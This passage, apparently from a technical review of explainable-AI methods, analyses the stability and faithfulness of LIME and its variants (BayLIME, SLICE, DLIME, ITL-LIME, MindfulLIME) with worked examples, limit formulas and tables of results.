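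Both calculations assume that the surrogate has the right form and that its errors are random. LIME's errors come from the surrogate's misfit to the model, and the pattern of samples determines them completely. For example, the earlier function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ is zero at both −1 and 1, so a design that samples only those two points gives a slope of exactly 0 on every run. Samples spread evenly between them give a slope of −0.4, and the true slope at $x = 0$ is −1. The two-point design is more precise, but it changes the limit explanation, and users would not notice the change by repeating the run because the result is always the same.

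A similar problem arises with on-off features. Take the earlier "cat" classifier, which needs at least one of two eye patches to be visible, and add a third patch that shows only background. Four samples are enough for a perfectly balanced design:

| Left eye | Right eye | Background | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.9 |
| on | off | off | 0.9 |
| off | on | off | 0.9 |
| off | off | on | 0.1 |

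Each eye gets its correct coefficient of 0.4. But the background gets a coefficient of −0.4, because the average prediction is 0.5 with the background on and 0.9 with it off, even though the background has no effect on the classifier's output. In this design, the background is on exactly when the two eyes are in the same state, so the regression attributes the interaction between the eyes to the background.

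Adding the exact opposite of each sample solves the problem here. The background is then on in four of eight samples, and the average prediction is 0.7 whether it is on or off. In general, pairs of opposites cancel every interaction between an even number of features, which removes a large part of the misfit without extra computation per sample. Liu and colleagues' sampler already does this with random patterns. LIME could adopt it by changing a few lines of code, at least for images, where each pattern and its opposite are equally likely.

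US-LIME, another method for tabular data, selects samples by *uncertainty sampling*, which favours points where the black box's predicted class is uncertain. This moves the surrogate towards the decision boundary, as in Laugel and colleagues' Local Surrogate, so it changes which part of the model the explanation describes as well as the precision of the coefficients. It also can't save queries as a planned design can, because the sampler has to query the model at a point to find out whether the prediction there is uncertain. A fair test against LIME would have to count the queries for rejected candidates and score both surrogates on the same set of points.

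## Trials of methods that add prior knowledge or remove the randomness

For a slow model, such as a large image network, drawing enough samples for a stable explanation may take too long. Some methods therefore add prior knowledge, such as an expected value for each coefficient. Others replace LIME's random draws with a fixed rule, so every run uses the same samples.

### A prior value for every coefficient

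*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) replaced LIME's ridge regression with a Bayesian one. Before the run, the user gives each coefficient a probable value and says how reliable these values are, and the samples then revise the values.

The regression has two precisions, each the inverse of a variance. $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior values $\mu_0$, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the black box's predictions around the surrogate, so a poor fit means a small $\alpha$. With $Z$ as the sample matrix, $W$ as the kernel weights and $\hat\beta$ as the ordinary weighted estimate from the samples, the revised coefficients are

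$$\mu_n = (\lambda I + \alpha Z^\top W Z)^{-1}\left(\lambda\mu_0 + \alpha Z^\top W Z\,\hat\beta\right)$$

For a single standardised feature and $n$ samples that all have kernel weight $w$, this becomes

$$\mu_n = \frac{\lambda\,\mu_0 + \alpha w n\,\hat\beta}{\lambda + \alpha w n}$$

This is an average of the prior value and the sample estimate, each weighted by its precision. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\alpha$ shows that the prior counts as much as $\lambda/\alpha$ samples of full weight. LIME's ridge regression is the special case in which every prior value is zero and $\lambda/\alpha$ is 1.

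Zhao and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the number of data points behind the prior, but the prior's influence also depends on the scale of the model's output. Suppose $\lambda$ is 20. If the model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 3, the prior counts as much as 20 × 3² = 180 samples. If the model predicts a probability and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the same prior counts as less than half a sample.

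In a hypothetical example, the true coefficient is −0.05, but the user expects +0.10 and gives this prior the weight of 200 samples. Without the prior, the estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03.

| Samples | Share of the prior | Average coefficient | Standard error | Correct sign without prior | Correct sign with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | +0.050 | 0.010 | 95% of runs | almost never |
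| 400 | 33% | 0.000 | 0.010 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 17% | −0.025 | 0.008 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2% | −0.047 | 0.003 | always | always |

With 100 samples, the prior cuts the standard error to a third, which would otherwise take nine times as many samples. If the prior value were correct, this would be a large improvement for almost no extra computation. Here the prior value is wrong, so the runs consistently give the coefficient the wrong sign, whereas plain LIME would get it right in 19 runs out of 20. Rerunning the explanation wouldn't reveal the mistake, but increasing the number of samples would, because the coefficient would keep falling.

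### Agreement between runs and between kernel widths

Zhao and colleagues measured seed instability by repeating each explanation 200 times and computing Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the runs. On the Boston house-price data, plain LIME's runs agreed very little with fewer than about 200 samples. A version of BayLIME that starts from prior values of zero and estimates both precisions from the samples was no better than LIME. An informative prior raised the agreement, and raised it more with $\lambda/\alpha$ = 200 than with $\lambda/\alpha$ = 20.

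In one of these experiments, agreement fell and then rose as the number of samples grew. The same happens in the hypothetical example, where all runs agree on the sign at 100 samples because the prior dominates, split evenly at 400, and agree again at 1,000 because the data dominate. A drop in agreement after adding samples may therefore mean that the data are starting to outweigh the prior.

Kendall's W gives all ranks equal weight, so Zhao and colleagues added a score based on the *index of dispersion*, the variance of a feature's rank divided by its mean rank. The score is the average of this index over the features, weighted by importance, and it is 0 when no rank changes. In their example, three runs rank four features, and only the bottom two, which have tiny coefficients, swap places once. The score is 0.005. If the top two had swapped instead, with the same average importances, it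 would be 0.21. Kendall's W is 0.91 in both cases.

As defined, the new score is zero whenever the ranks agree, so it can't distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different coefficients, although the paper claims it can.

To test robustness to kernel width, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of widths from a plausible range. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two resulting lists of coefficients by the difference between the widths, then took the median across all pairs. They used 1,000 samples per explanation to keep noise from the random seed low. Explanations from the versions with an informative prior changed clearly less than LIME's did.

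This improvement disappears as the number of samples grows, because the prior's influence goes to zero and BayLIME approaches the same limit explanation as unpenalised LIME with the same kernel width. The prior therefore hides the explanation's dependence on the settings only while samples are scarce. But with a very narrow kernel, the samples' total weight is close to zero, so LIME returns coefficients near zero and BayLIME returns the prior. A method that always returned the prior, regardless of the black box, would score perfectly on both tests.

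Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make BayLIME's explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They answer that a prior is evidence like any other, and that it is unwise to discard evidence without good reason. This is a fair defence of Bayesian methods in general, but it depends on the prior coming from a reliable source.

### Where the prior values come from

In the tests of repeated runs and kernel widths, the prior values were averages of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs, so they describe how the model usually treats such inputs. If the model treats one applicant differently from similar applicants, the prior pulls the explanation towards the usual pattern and away from the difference, which is what the user most needs to know. The measured stability also depends on every run using the same prior. Users who pick different sets of similar inputs would have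 different priors and could get different explanations.

For images, Zhao and colleagues took the prior from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients and last convolutional layer to produce a heat map of important areas. They averaged the heat map within each superpixel and rescaled it to the range of LIME's coefficients. They compared the methods by insertion and deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per sample size. BayLIME scored better than LIME and KernelSHAP, mainly with 100 to 400 samples, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew. But Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so this version doesn't work with a black box.

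They also tested two sabotaged traffic-sign networks. An attacker had trained each network to misclassify any image containing a small pattern, the trigger, so the correct explanation is known. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. The scores are the average overlap between the explanation and the true trigger on 500 images, measured by the Jaccard index of their areas.

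| Method | BadNet network | TrojanAttack network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

For BadNet, the reconstructed trigger did not overlap the real one, but it still improved the explanation slightly, so an imprecise prior can help. The reconstructed trigger lay close to the real one, and Zhao and colleagues had spread it over the neighbouring pixels before using it. None of the experiments used a deliberately misleading prior, such as one marking the opposite corner of the image.

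### Dropping superpixels whose sign changes

In plain LIME, a superpixel can raise the predicted probability in one run and lower it in the next. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, remove such superpixels from the explanation. Their method works as follows:

1. SLICE draws perturbed images as LIME does and records the predictions.
2. It resamples these data with replacement 10,000 times and fits a ridge regression to each version.
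3. For each superpixel, it estimates the probability $p$ that the coefficient is positive and computes the *sign entropy*, $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 0 if the sign never changes and 1 if both signs are equally likely.
4. It drops every superpixel with a sign entropy above 0.
5. It repeats the procedure on the remaining superpixels until all their signs are stable, or for at most ten rounds.

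Resampling needs no new queries, so this method can estimate seed noise from a single run with little extra computation. The test is also strict, because SLICE keeps only superpixels whose coefficients are at least about 3.7 standard errors from zero, the distance at which a coefficient changes sign once in 10,000 resamplings. With 500 equally weighted samples and a misfit of 0.15, a superpixel would need a coefficient of about 0.05 to pass. SLICE would leave out a superpixel with a real effect of 0.03, and users might conclude that the model ignores it.

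The SLICE paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on what happens to a dropped superpixel. According to the text, SLICE stops covering it in later rounds. The algorithm only deletes its column from the existing data, so the superpixel still affects the predictions and adds to the noise in the other coefficients.

The method also changes the fill. It blurs a superpixel slightly instead of covering it, and chooses the strength of the blur, σ, separately for each image and network. The chosen σ is the one with the highest *adjusted R²*,

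$$\bar R^2 = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $p$ the number of superpixels. The correction offsets the tendency of R² to rise with every additional feature.

This rule does not require the blur to have a noticeable effect, and it tends to favour a weak blur because a network's response to very small changes is nearly linear. Bora and colleagues show results for σ between 0.1 and 1 pixel. By the formula for Gaussian blur, a pixel keeps over 98% of its own value at σ = 0.3, and at σ = 0.1 the image does not change at all within a computer's normal precision. A SLICE explanation therefore describes how the network reacts to a slight loss of sharpness in each region, not what would happen without the region.

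### SLICE compared with LIME and BayLIME

Bora and colleagues tested two networks, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, on 50 pet photographs and 50 everyday scenes, with 20 runs for each combination. They gave BayLIME a Grad-CAM prior. They scored consistency by multiplying 1 minus the average sign entropy by the average rank-biased overlap between runs. They set the overlap's parameter to 0.2, which puts 80% of the weight on first place in the ranking.

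SLICE scored far higher than both other methods. Part of this advantage comes from the score itself, because one of its two factors measures the sign changes that SLICE filters out. When Bora and colleagues tested the components separately, the blur alone came close to the full method, while dropping superpixels but still using LIME's usual covering helped less. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing images that barely differ from the original.

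Bora and colleagues tested fidelity by replacing superpixels with blurred versions in order of importance and measuring the change in the prediction. SLICE scored significantly better than LIME for both networks and both collections, but the differences were tiny. The median improvement in the area under the deletion and insertion curves was between 0.002 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bora and colleagues attribute the low scores on a related measure to the weak blur.

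This test also favours SLICE, which ranks superpixels by the effect of blurring them, whereas LIME in this experiment ranked them by the effect of painting them black. A poor LIME score means that the effect of painting a superpixel black is a poor predictor of the effect of blurring it slightly. LIME could still have ranked the superpixels correctly by the effect of painting them black.

Bora and colleagues estimated the probability that an explanation gets a negative fidelity score, meaning that the prediction moves in the opposite direction to what the explanation implies. This probability was between 23% and 64% for BayLIME, between 32% and 57% for LIME, and at most 5% for SLICE. It was higher for BayLIME than for LIME in six of eight comparisons. BayLIME's Grad-CAM prior therefore did not reliably improve fidelity here, in contrast to Zhao and colleagues' own tests. The different fill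 may explain the disagreement.

SLICE took 89 seconds per image with Inception V3 and 45 seconds with ResNet-50, compared with 19 and 12 seconds for LIME. Bora and colleagues did not test plain LIME with the same running time as SLICE, which would let it draw about four times as many samples and halve its standard errors.

### Perfect repeatability from a fixed seed

Some methods are designed to produce identical explanations on every run. Ordinary LIME with a fixed random seed also does this, and would score perfectly on the Jaccard index, Kendall's W and every other measure of agreement.

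But LIME's errors would remain with a fixed seed. In the earlier example, where two superpixels had coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025, LIME put them in the wrong order in about 35% of runs with 1,000 samples. If an auditor explains 100 images with such a pair and always uses the same seed, about 35 explanations will have the wrong order. Without a fixed seed, a second run would at least show that the order is uncertain.

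A stability score of 100% is therefore no evidence of quality when the method's design guarantees it. In *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), Zafar and Khan concede that setting the seed removes the randomness, but argue that the random samples themselves are the larger problem, because they can differ greatly from the data the model was trained to handle and so make the explanation misleading. This argument is about fidelity rather than repeatability, and studies of deterministic methods report fidelity as well.

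### Training rows instead of random samples

DLIME, a method for tables, makes no artificial samples at all. In their original paper, Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, describe these steps:

1. Hierarchical clustering starts with every training row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters.
2. DLIME cuts the resulting tree where the gap between successive merges is largest, which fixes the number of clusters.
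3. It finds the training row nearest to the input and takes the whole cluster to which that row belongs.
4. It fits a linear regression to the rows of that cluster and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

They trained a random forest and a small neural network on each of three medical datasets and ran LIME and DLIME ten times on one randomly selected test case. The table gives LIME's average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. DLIME's distance was always 0.

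| Dataset | Patients | LIME, random forest | LIME, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 9.43% | 57.95% |
| Liver disease | 583 | 17.87% | 55.00% |
| Hepatitis | 80 | 16.46% | 39.04% |

LIME was much less stable for the neural network on every dataset. Each row has only one test case, though, so the difference could be due to which cases were selected.

All three datasets split into just two clusters, so every patient in a cluster gets an explanation based on the same rows. That makes it closer to a summary of half the dataset than to an explanation of one prediction. Explanations for two patients in the same cluster could differ only if the rows were weighted by distance.

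Small datasets cause another problem, as Zafar and Khan acknowledge. The hepatitis data have 80 patients and 20 features. Using 80% of the patients for training and splitting them into two clusters leaves each regression with about 32 rows on average. An ordinary regression on that data would reach an R² of about 0.6 even if the predictions were pure noise, because it fits 20 features to only about 32 rows. LIME, in contrast, can query the model on 5,000 samples however few patients there are.

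DLIME also depends on chance in a way that its stability score does not measure, because its training rows are a sample of patients. A hospital that had treated 80 other patients would get different coefficients. Repeating the clustering and regression on resampled training data would show how large this effect is.

Using real rows can also hide which feature the model uses. Suppose two blood values rise and fall together in every training row, and the model uses only one of them. A regression on those rows can't identify which one, because the values never vary separately. LIME's table sampler avoids this problem by drawing each column independently. Its samples may be unrealistic, as Zafar and Khan complain, but they show which of the two values the model uses.

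### Measures of DLIME's quality

In their 2021 paper, Zafar and Khan added DLIME-Tree, a version whose surrogate is a small random forest, and tested the methods on six synthetic and six real datasets. To measure quality, they trained a logistic regression on the same training data and treated it as the true model. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between the regression's coefficients and those in the explanation, averaged over all test cases.

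DLIME or DLIME-Tree matched or exceeded LIME on almost all datasets. LIME was significantly better on one synthetic dataset, and a variant with a different clustering algorithm performed best on another. Zafar and Khan suspect that poor neighbourhoods caused these exceptions.

The score is a weak test of faithfulness because the logistic regression is a separate model from the black boxes, which were random forests and neural networks. An explanation that correctly described a forest's unusual treatment of one patient would score lower. A binary logistic regression has only one list of coefficients for the whole dataset, so a method could get a perfect score by returning that list for every patient. DLIME's large clusters bring its explanations closer to that single list.

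### Borrowing rows from a related dataset

*ITL-LIME* addresses the shortage of training rows by borrowing real rows from a larger dataset with the same columns. It works as follows:

1. K-medoids clustering divides the larger dataset into groups, each represented by one of its own rows.
2. ITL-LIME selects the group whose representative is closest to the input and has the same label.
3. It adds the input's nearest neighbours from the small dataset.
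4. It trains a neural network, the *encoder*, on the combined rows. The encoder learns to give a row and a partly altered copy of it similar codes, and to give different rows different codes.
5. It weights each row by its distance from the input, measured between codes, and fits the linear surrogate to the black box's predictions for these rows.

In the diabetes data, 96,738 patient records from the mainland United States are used to help explain models trained on 763 patients from the Virgin Islands or 523 from Guam. A second collection, on depression among Indian students, has 11,440 records from western India and two smaller sets of 650 and 625. The four small sets and two types of black box, a support-vector machine and a neural network, give eight settings, each with 40 explained predictions.

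The comparison covers seven methods run on the same data. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang) and US-LIME change the number or choice of samples, while ALIME weights random samples using a neural network. Stability is the Jaccard index of the top three features over five runs. Fidelity is the AUC of the surrogate against the black box's predictions. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and lower values are better. The table gives one setting and the averages over all eight settings, calculated from the published results.

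| Method | Stability, Virgin Islands, neural network | Stability, average | Fidelity, average | Sensitivity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| ALIME | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| US-LIME | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| S-LIME | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| BayLIME | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

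The stability scores barely distinguish the better methods. BayLIME scores 1.00 in six of the eight settings even though it draws random samples, and comparing only three features over five runs gives the explanations few chances to differ. ITL-LIME's design does not guarantee its score of 1.00, because its clustering starts from randomly chosen rows and its encoder trains on randomly altered copies. The score is either a genuine result or the effect of a fixed seed.

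The fidelity column is more informative. ITL-LIME has the highest AUC in all eight settings, and DLIME beats plain LIME in each of them, although *ITL-LIME* warns that small samples may degrade DLIME's clusters. A few hundred rows therefore seem to be enough for DLIME to compete with LIME on data with 10 to 16 features. The comparison doesn't test whether DLIME does worse on a dataset as small as the one with 80 hepatitis patients.

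Without the borrowed rows, the fidelity of *ITL-LIME* drops, for example from 0.91 to 0.84 for the neural network on the Guam data. This reduced version scores slightly below DLIME in all four settings tested, so the gain over DLIME depends on having a suitable larger dataset.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between LIME and the methods that use real rows. If each surrogate's AUC is calculated on points in its own neighbourhood, the scores have the same problem as those in Khadka and colleagues' comparison, where the methods were tested on tasks of different difficulty. ITL-LIME also does best in a second comparison, which applies all surrogates to the same real test cases. But that comparison scores the surrogates against the patients' true diagnoses, not the black box's predictions. A surrogate could do well because it is a good general model of diabetes, even if it doesn't match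 the black box's behaviour near one patient.

The neighbourhoods also seem to be very large. Dividing 11,440 students into 15 groups gives about 760 per group, and the smallest recommended ratio adds half that number, about 380 neighbours, from a small dataset of at most 650 students. For the diabetes data, the same calculation gives over 3,200 neighbours, several times as many as the small datasets contain, so the procedure there must have involved some further selection.

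The borrowed rows are real, but they come from a different population. A network trained only on patients from Guam may make odd predictions for combinations of values that are common on the mainland and rare in Guam. The encoder's weights are meant to limit this problem, and judging by the fidelity scores, they partly do.

### A systematic search on chest X-rays

Images have no equivalent of a nearby training row, because the superpixels of one photograph do not correspond to those of another. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025), in *MindfulLIME*, therefore keep LIME's switching of superpixels but choose the combinations systematically:

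1. MindfulLIME treats the superpixels as points in a network and connects those that touch.
2. It switches off each superpixel alone, using the superpixel's mean colour, and queries the classifier.
3. If the predicted probability of the disease stays above a threshold, it keeps the sample. Otherwise, it discards the sample and removes that superpixel from the search.
4. It extends each kept sample by switching off a neighbouring superpixel as well, and applies the same threshold.
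5. It stops when no new combination passes.

The threshold for each disease is the classifier's average probability on a small set of X-rays that it labelled correctly. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar regard a low probability as a sign that the altered image no longer resembles real X-rays. They tested the method on VinDr-CXR, a collection of X-rays annotated with the locations of abnormalities, and report 100% stability under identical conditions. They also report that its explanations are closer to these annotations than LIME's, while using fewer samples.

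The search does test images with only one or two superpixels covered, which LIME's image sampler almost never produces. Users probably have such images in mind when they ask how much a region matters.

But the threshold selects samples by the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.8 for pneumonia, the threshold is 0.7, and covering the superpixel with the affected area lowers the probability to 0.3. MindfulLIME discards that sample and never covers the superpixel again. The superpixel is then visible in every remaining sample, so a ridge regression on those samples would give it a coefficient of zero, even though it is the most important one. The reported improvement in localisation suggests that the full implementation handles removed superpixels in some other way, but the published sampling algorithm includes no such step.

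An average is also an odd threshold because, if the probabilities are spread roughly evenly around it, about half of all correctly labelled X-rays start out below it. For those X-rays, the search would keep only the few samples in which covering a region raises the probability. The problem is worse for the second and third most likely diseases, which the method also explains.

Localisation is a better measure than repeatability because fixing the seed can't systematically improve it. But as with the hand-marked parasites in Schallner and colleagues' blood-cell study, the classifier may be using something other than the annotated area, such as a marker on the film.

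A simpler baseline would be to rank the superpixels by how far the probability falls when each is covered alone, which MindfulLIME already measures in its second step. This ranking takes one query per superpixel, needs no regression or threshold, and is deterministic for a fixed segmentation. In the pneumonia example, it would put the affected area first. It would miss a disease visible in both lungs if either side is enough for the diagnosis, since covering one side would leave the probability high. MindfulLIME would probably miss that too, because it discards any sample in which the disease is no longer visible.

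## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

To check whether a stable explanation is also correct, researchers need a simple model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, for which they can write down what LIME should return. Garreau argues that if a method can't explain a linear model, there is little reason to trust its explanations of a deep network.

### A linear model

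For linear models on tabular data, each limit coefficient is proportional to the slope of its column, as the earlier formula shows. Garreau also proves that a column the model never uses gets a limit coefficient of exactly zero, whether or not the model is linear. This is because LIME draws each column independently, so if the model ignores a column, the average prediction is the same inside and outside the input's range for that column. In a test on a wine-quality model that ignored six columns, LIME gave those columns coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise.

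One example is the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, which ignores a third column. Each column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, LIME divides each column into four ranges, and the input being explained is (1, 8, 3).

| Column | Slope | Input's range | Mean in that range | Average of the other means | Limit coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 6.7 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
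| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 0 |

LIME finds the right two columns, but it ranks $x_2$ first even though $x_1$ has twice the slope. This ranking is reasonable if the user wants to know what sets this input apart, because its $x_2$ value is far from average. KernelSHAP, which multiplies each slope by the value's distance from the mean, would also rank $x_2$ first, giving it 8 and $x_1$ 2. But anyone who reads LIME's coefficients as slopes will be misled. If $x_1$ changes from 1 to −1, its coefficient changes from 6.7 to −6.7, while its slope is still 2.

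Garreau and von Luxburg likewise warn against relying on the size of the coefficients. They ran their modified LIME 20 times on $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight other columns that the model ignored. Only the first two columns had coefficients clearly different from zero. Their signs were right, but their values were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two slopes are equally large.

### A kernel width that hides a feature

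When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, $x_2$ disappeared from the explanation while $x_1$ stayed. The new width was not small enough to make all the coefficients collapse.

Their version of LIME weights samples by their actual distance from the input, whereas the official package counts the columns in which a sample falls outside the input's range. As the kernel widens, the centre of the weighted samples moves from the input towards the training mean. If the centre passes through the middle of the input's range on the way, then at that width the average value of the column is the same inside and outside the range. A linear model's coefficient for that column is then zero, whatever the slope. For a column with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an input value $\xi$ and a range with midpoint $m$, this happens at

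$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi - m}{m - \mu}$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive, which means that the midpoint lies between the training mean and the input. For example, if the column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile range runs from 0 to 0.67, and an input value of 0.43 gives a zero coefficient at a width of 0.53.

In the official package, changing the width can't have this effect on the explanation of a linear model, but changing the number of ranges can, as in the earlier comparison of four and five ranges. For curved models, the width matters in the official package too. Garreau ran LIME 100 times at various widths on a kernel regression, a smooth nonlinear model, trained on the wine data. One of the coefficients he plots changed sign as the width grew.

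### A decision tree

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives every point in a box the same prediction. Garreau derives LIME's limit coefficients for such models and finds that a column can get a large coefficient even where the prediction is constant.

A tree with two splits is enough to show this. Suppose it returns 1 if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are above 5, and 0 otherwise. The columns again spread from −10 to 10 with four ranges, so the region where the tree returns 1 fills the top range of both columns. At the package's default width for two columns, 1.06, Garreau's formula gives these limit coefficients:

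| Input | Prediction | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) | 1 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| (9, −9) | 0 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| (−9, −9) | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

LIME's explanation for (9, −9) is misleading. It gives $x_1$ twice the weight of $x_2$, but $x_1$ has no effect on this prediction, because the tree returns 0 for every value of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is −9. Raising $x_2$ above 5 would change the prediction to 1.

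LIME does this because it also varies $x_2$, and in the samples where $x_2$ is high, a high $x_1$ does matter. The kernel hardly reduces the influence of those samples, because it only counts how many columns differ from the input. A sample at (9, 9) is much further from the input than one at (9, −4), but both differ from it in one column.

With 5,000 samples, the coefficient of $x_1$ has a standard error of about 0.01, so almost every run ranks $x_1$ first. Garreau found the same reproducibility in 100 runs on trees of depth three, where the coefficients clustered around the values that his formula predicts, including the artefacts.

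A kernel width below about 0.67 would rank $x_2$ first in this example. But the default width increases with the number of columns in the table. With eight unused columns added, it rises to 2.37, and the coefficients become +0.24 and −0.09.

Garreau expects these artefacts to be less visible in data with many columns, because an input is then less likely to share a range with a distant region of high predictions. This is true of regions that restrict every column, but a box in a decision tree restricts only the columns the tree splits on to reach it, at most three in a tree of depth three. Adding unused columns doesn't make a match with such a box any rarer. As a remedy, he proposes a distance that also depends on the actual values, which would reduce the weight of the sample at (9, 9).

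### A model that switches between two formulas

*Regional Explanations* tests LIME on models that use different columns in different parts of the data. The simplest has six independent columns with values between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

For an input with $x_6 = -0.5$, the correct local answer is $x_1$ and $x_2$. The test leaves out the switching column $x_6$, takes the two columns with the largest coefficients in absolute value, and counts how many are correct. Two harder models add curved terms and products of columns. The table gives the share of correct columns over 50 runs and the share a random choice would get right.

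| Model | Correct columns | Random choice | LIME | Local Shapley values | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 of 5 | 40% | 53% | 41% | 97% |
| Curved | 3 of 9 | 33% | 43% | 30% | 86% |
| Products | 4 of 8 | 50% | 44% | 44% | 67% |

Local Shapley values divide a prediction among the columns by averaging over all combinations of columns. R-LOCO, the paper's own method, measures how much the prediction error grows when a column is left out, averaged over a group of rows for which the columns matter in similar ways. The test suits R-LOCO because each model consists of a few regions with a constant structure, which R-LOCO is designed to find. Even with that advantage for R-LOCO taken into account, LIME's scores are poor. A method that only identified the columns the model never uses, and chose at random among the others, would score 50% on the linear model.

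The limit formula explains much of this result. With quartile ranges and the default width for six columns, the kernel raises the share of weight on samples from the correct side of the switch from 50% to only 52%. LIME therefore multiplies the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.52 and those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ by 0.48. The quartile range a value falls in matters far more, because the outer ranges give coefficients three times as large as the inner ones. For the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.5), the limit coefficients are 0.17 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.48 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, so LIME selects the two columns that the model does not use on this side of the switch.

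Averaged over all inputs, the limit explanation at these settings would find about 69% of the correct columns, so nearly a third of the selections would be wrong even with unlimited samples. The remaining gap, from 69% down to 53%, may come from sampling noise or from different settings in the paper. An appendix to *Regional Explanations* covers reproducibility and sensitivity to the kernel width as separate problems.

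The paper counts any weight on an inactive column as an error. This strict standard seems fair because LIME is meant to explain a single prediction. It would be too strict for a user who wanted to know how the model treats $x_3$ in general, since $x_3$ matters for half of all inputs.

### Two different answers for an attention model

The correct explanation is harder to define for a language model, even when every parameter is known. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* analyses a classifier with one attention layer that labels reviews as positive or negative. The layer turns each word into a list of numbers called its value, $v$, and gives the word an attention weight, $\alpha$. A final linear layer, $w$, then turns the weighted average of the values into a score. The paper's model averages several such units, called heads, but the formulas are easier to read for one.

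LIME deletes a word by putting a placeholder in its position. For a long text in which word $j$ occurs once, its limit coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_j\, w v_j - \alpha_h\, w v_h\right)$$

where $\alpha_h$ and $v_h$ are the attention weight and value at that position if every word in the text were a placeholder. The coefficient therefore compares what the word adds to the score with what a placeholder would add.

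The gradient describes how the score responds to a tiny change in the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word at the start. It is

$$\alpha_j W_v^\top w^\top + \frac{\alpha_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\; w\,(v_j - \bar v)\; W_k^\top q$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that turn an embedding into a value and a *key*. The key and the *query* $q$ together determine the attention weight. The average value is $\bar v$, and $d_{\text{att}}$ is the dimension of a key. The first term differs between words only in size. Multiplying it by the word's embedding gives $\alpha_j w v_j$, the leading term in LIME's formula. This helps explain why "gradient times input", a common variant, is closer to LIME than the plain gradient is. In the paper's example review, only LIME and gradient times input marked words as counting against the predicted label.

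The formula closely matched five default LIME runs on a review with 71 distinct words. Over the whole test set, the distance between LIME's list of coefficients and the predicted list averaged 0.81. For a text with 71 distinct words, that is an error of about 0.1 per word, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the coefficients. The theorem assumes that no word occurs twice, but the experiments included texts with repeated words.

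LIME thus returns roughly what the theory predicts but still disagrees with the gradient. Neither is wrong, because LIME describes the effect of replacing a whole word, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the word's embedding. LIME and gradients are more closely related for images. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble *integrated gradients* summed over each superpixel. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the original, so like LIME it uses heavily altered images as well as the original.

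### Stability and correctness combined

The models above include an example of every combination of stability and faithfulness. Here, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves at the input.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | $10x_1 - 10x_2$ at width 1: the right two columns with the right signs | The tree at (9, −9): $x_1$ ranks first although it has no effect |
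| **Unstable** | The tree at (9, 9): both columns matter equally, so their order is random | The switching model at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, −0.5): an inactive column often reaches the top two |

A rank-based stability score would count the tie at (9, 9) against LIME, although both coefficients are correct.

In the last example, the limit coefficients are 0.52 for the two active columns and 0.48 for the two inactive ones. With 5,000 samples, roughly three runs in ten would put an inactive column in the top two. More samples would make the top two stable and correct, but the inactive columns would keep almost the same weight as the active ones, and a user who looked only at the selected columns would miss this.

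### What R² certifies

R² measures the fit only on LIME's own weighted samples, so neither a high nor a low value is enough to tell whether the explanation is correct for the unaltered input.

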